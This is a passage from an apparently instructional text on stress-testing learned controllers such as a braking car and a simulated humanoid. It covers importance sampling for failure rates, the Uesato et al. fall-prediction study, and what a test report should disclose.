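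The estimate is correct on average only if q can produce every failure that p can. In practice, q also has to produce each kind of failure reasonably often. Suppose a software fault also makes the car crash when μ is above 0.95. This adds 0.0062 to the failure rate, bringing it to 0.0085, but q would produce such a road only about once in 20 million draws. The estimate would stay near 0.0023, with no sign of the error. One safeguard is to draw half of the scenarios from p and half from q, and to use the average of the two densities in the weights. With 1,000 rollouts in total, this gives about a 96% chance of seeing the second kind of failure.

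For plain gradient ascent, q is hard to compute because each final scenario depends on its starting point through many steps. RADIUM's sampling density is known only up to a constant factor, so a tester can use its samples to compare how likely different failures are, but not to estimate how often the controller fails. Either method can help the tester build a usable q, for example by centring a normal distribution on each failure found and mixing in p. New rollouts sampled from that mixture have known weights.

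This works best with few parameters. If p is a standard normal distribution and q is 10% too narrow, the average squared weight is 1.03 with one parameter but about 80,000 with 400. With 400 parameters, a few very large weights dominate the estimate.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used importance weights on learned controllers. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding one fall. The researchers instead trained a network to predict falls from the starting posture, using data from earlier in training, when the controller fell more often. Their method draws many postures at random and tests the one with the highest predicted risk of a fall, without using simulator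 gradients.

To estimate the failure rate, they drew postures from a density q proportional to p√f, where p is the original density of postures and f is the predicted probability of a fall. This choice of q minimizes the integral of p²f/q, on which the variance of the estimate depends. The square root appears because chance also affects the outcome.

| Median controller | Random testing | With the predictor |
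|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving: episodes to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

The rate estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a fall about 3,000 times quicker but estimating the rate only 34 times quicker, because an estimate requires a representative sample of all the dangerous postures rather than just one. The method also assumes that earlier versions of the controller failed in similar ways. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside it, which at worst doubles the work.

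### What to disclose

A reader can judge a stress test only if the report gives enough detail to tell a robust controller from a weak search. It should include:

- the scenario parameters, their allowed ranges and the scenario distribution, since a test with friction between 0.3 and 1 gives no information about black ice;
- the cost function, the failure threshold and any penalties for implausible behaviour;
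- the simulator's version, time step and number of solver passes, along with any softened physics or surrogate model;
- the budget for each method in rollouts and computing time, including the time spent training surrogates;
- the number of restarts, how the tester chose them and how many led to a failure;
- the results of the gradient checks, including some near the failure threshold and at the full horizon;
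- the results of random search and at least one other black-box search with the same computing budget;
- whether the tester tuned the search on this controller or on another one;
- how many failures recurred in the original simulator, how many were avoidable and how many the tester tried on hardware;
- for any failure rate, the sampling density, the number of failures and the largest weights.

For the braking car, a careful report of an empty search might read: "Gradient ascent from 50 random starts found no collision for friction between 0.45 and 1. CMA-ES found none with the same computing budget. All 3,000 random drives within this range also passed, so the simulated failure rate there is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence."
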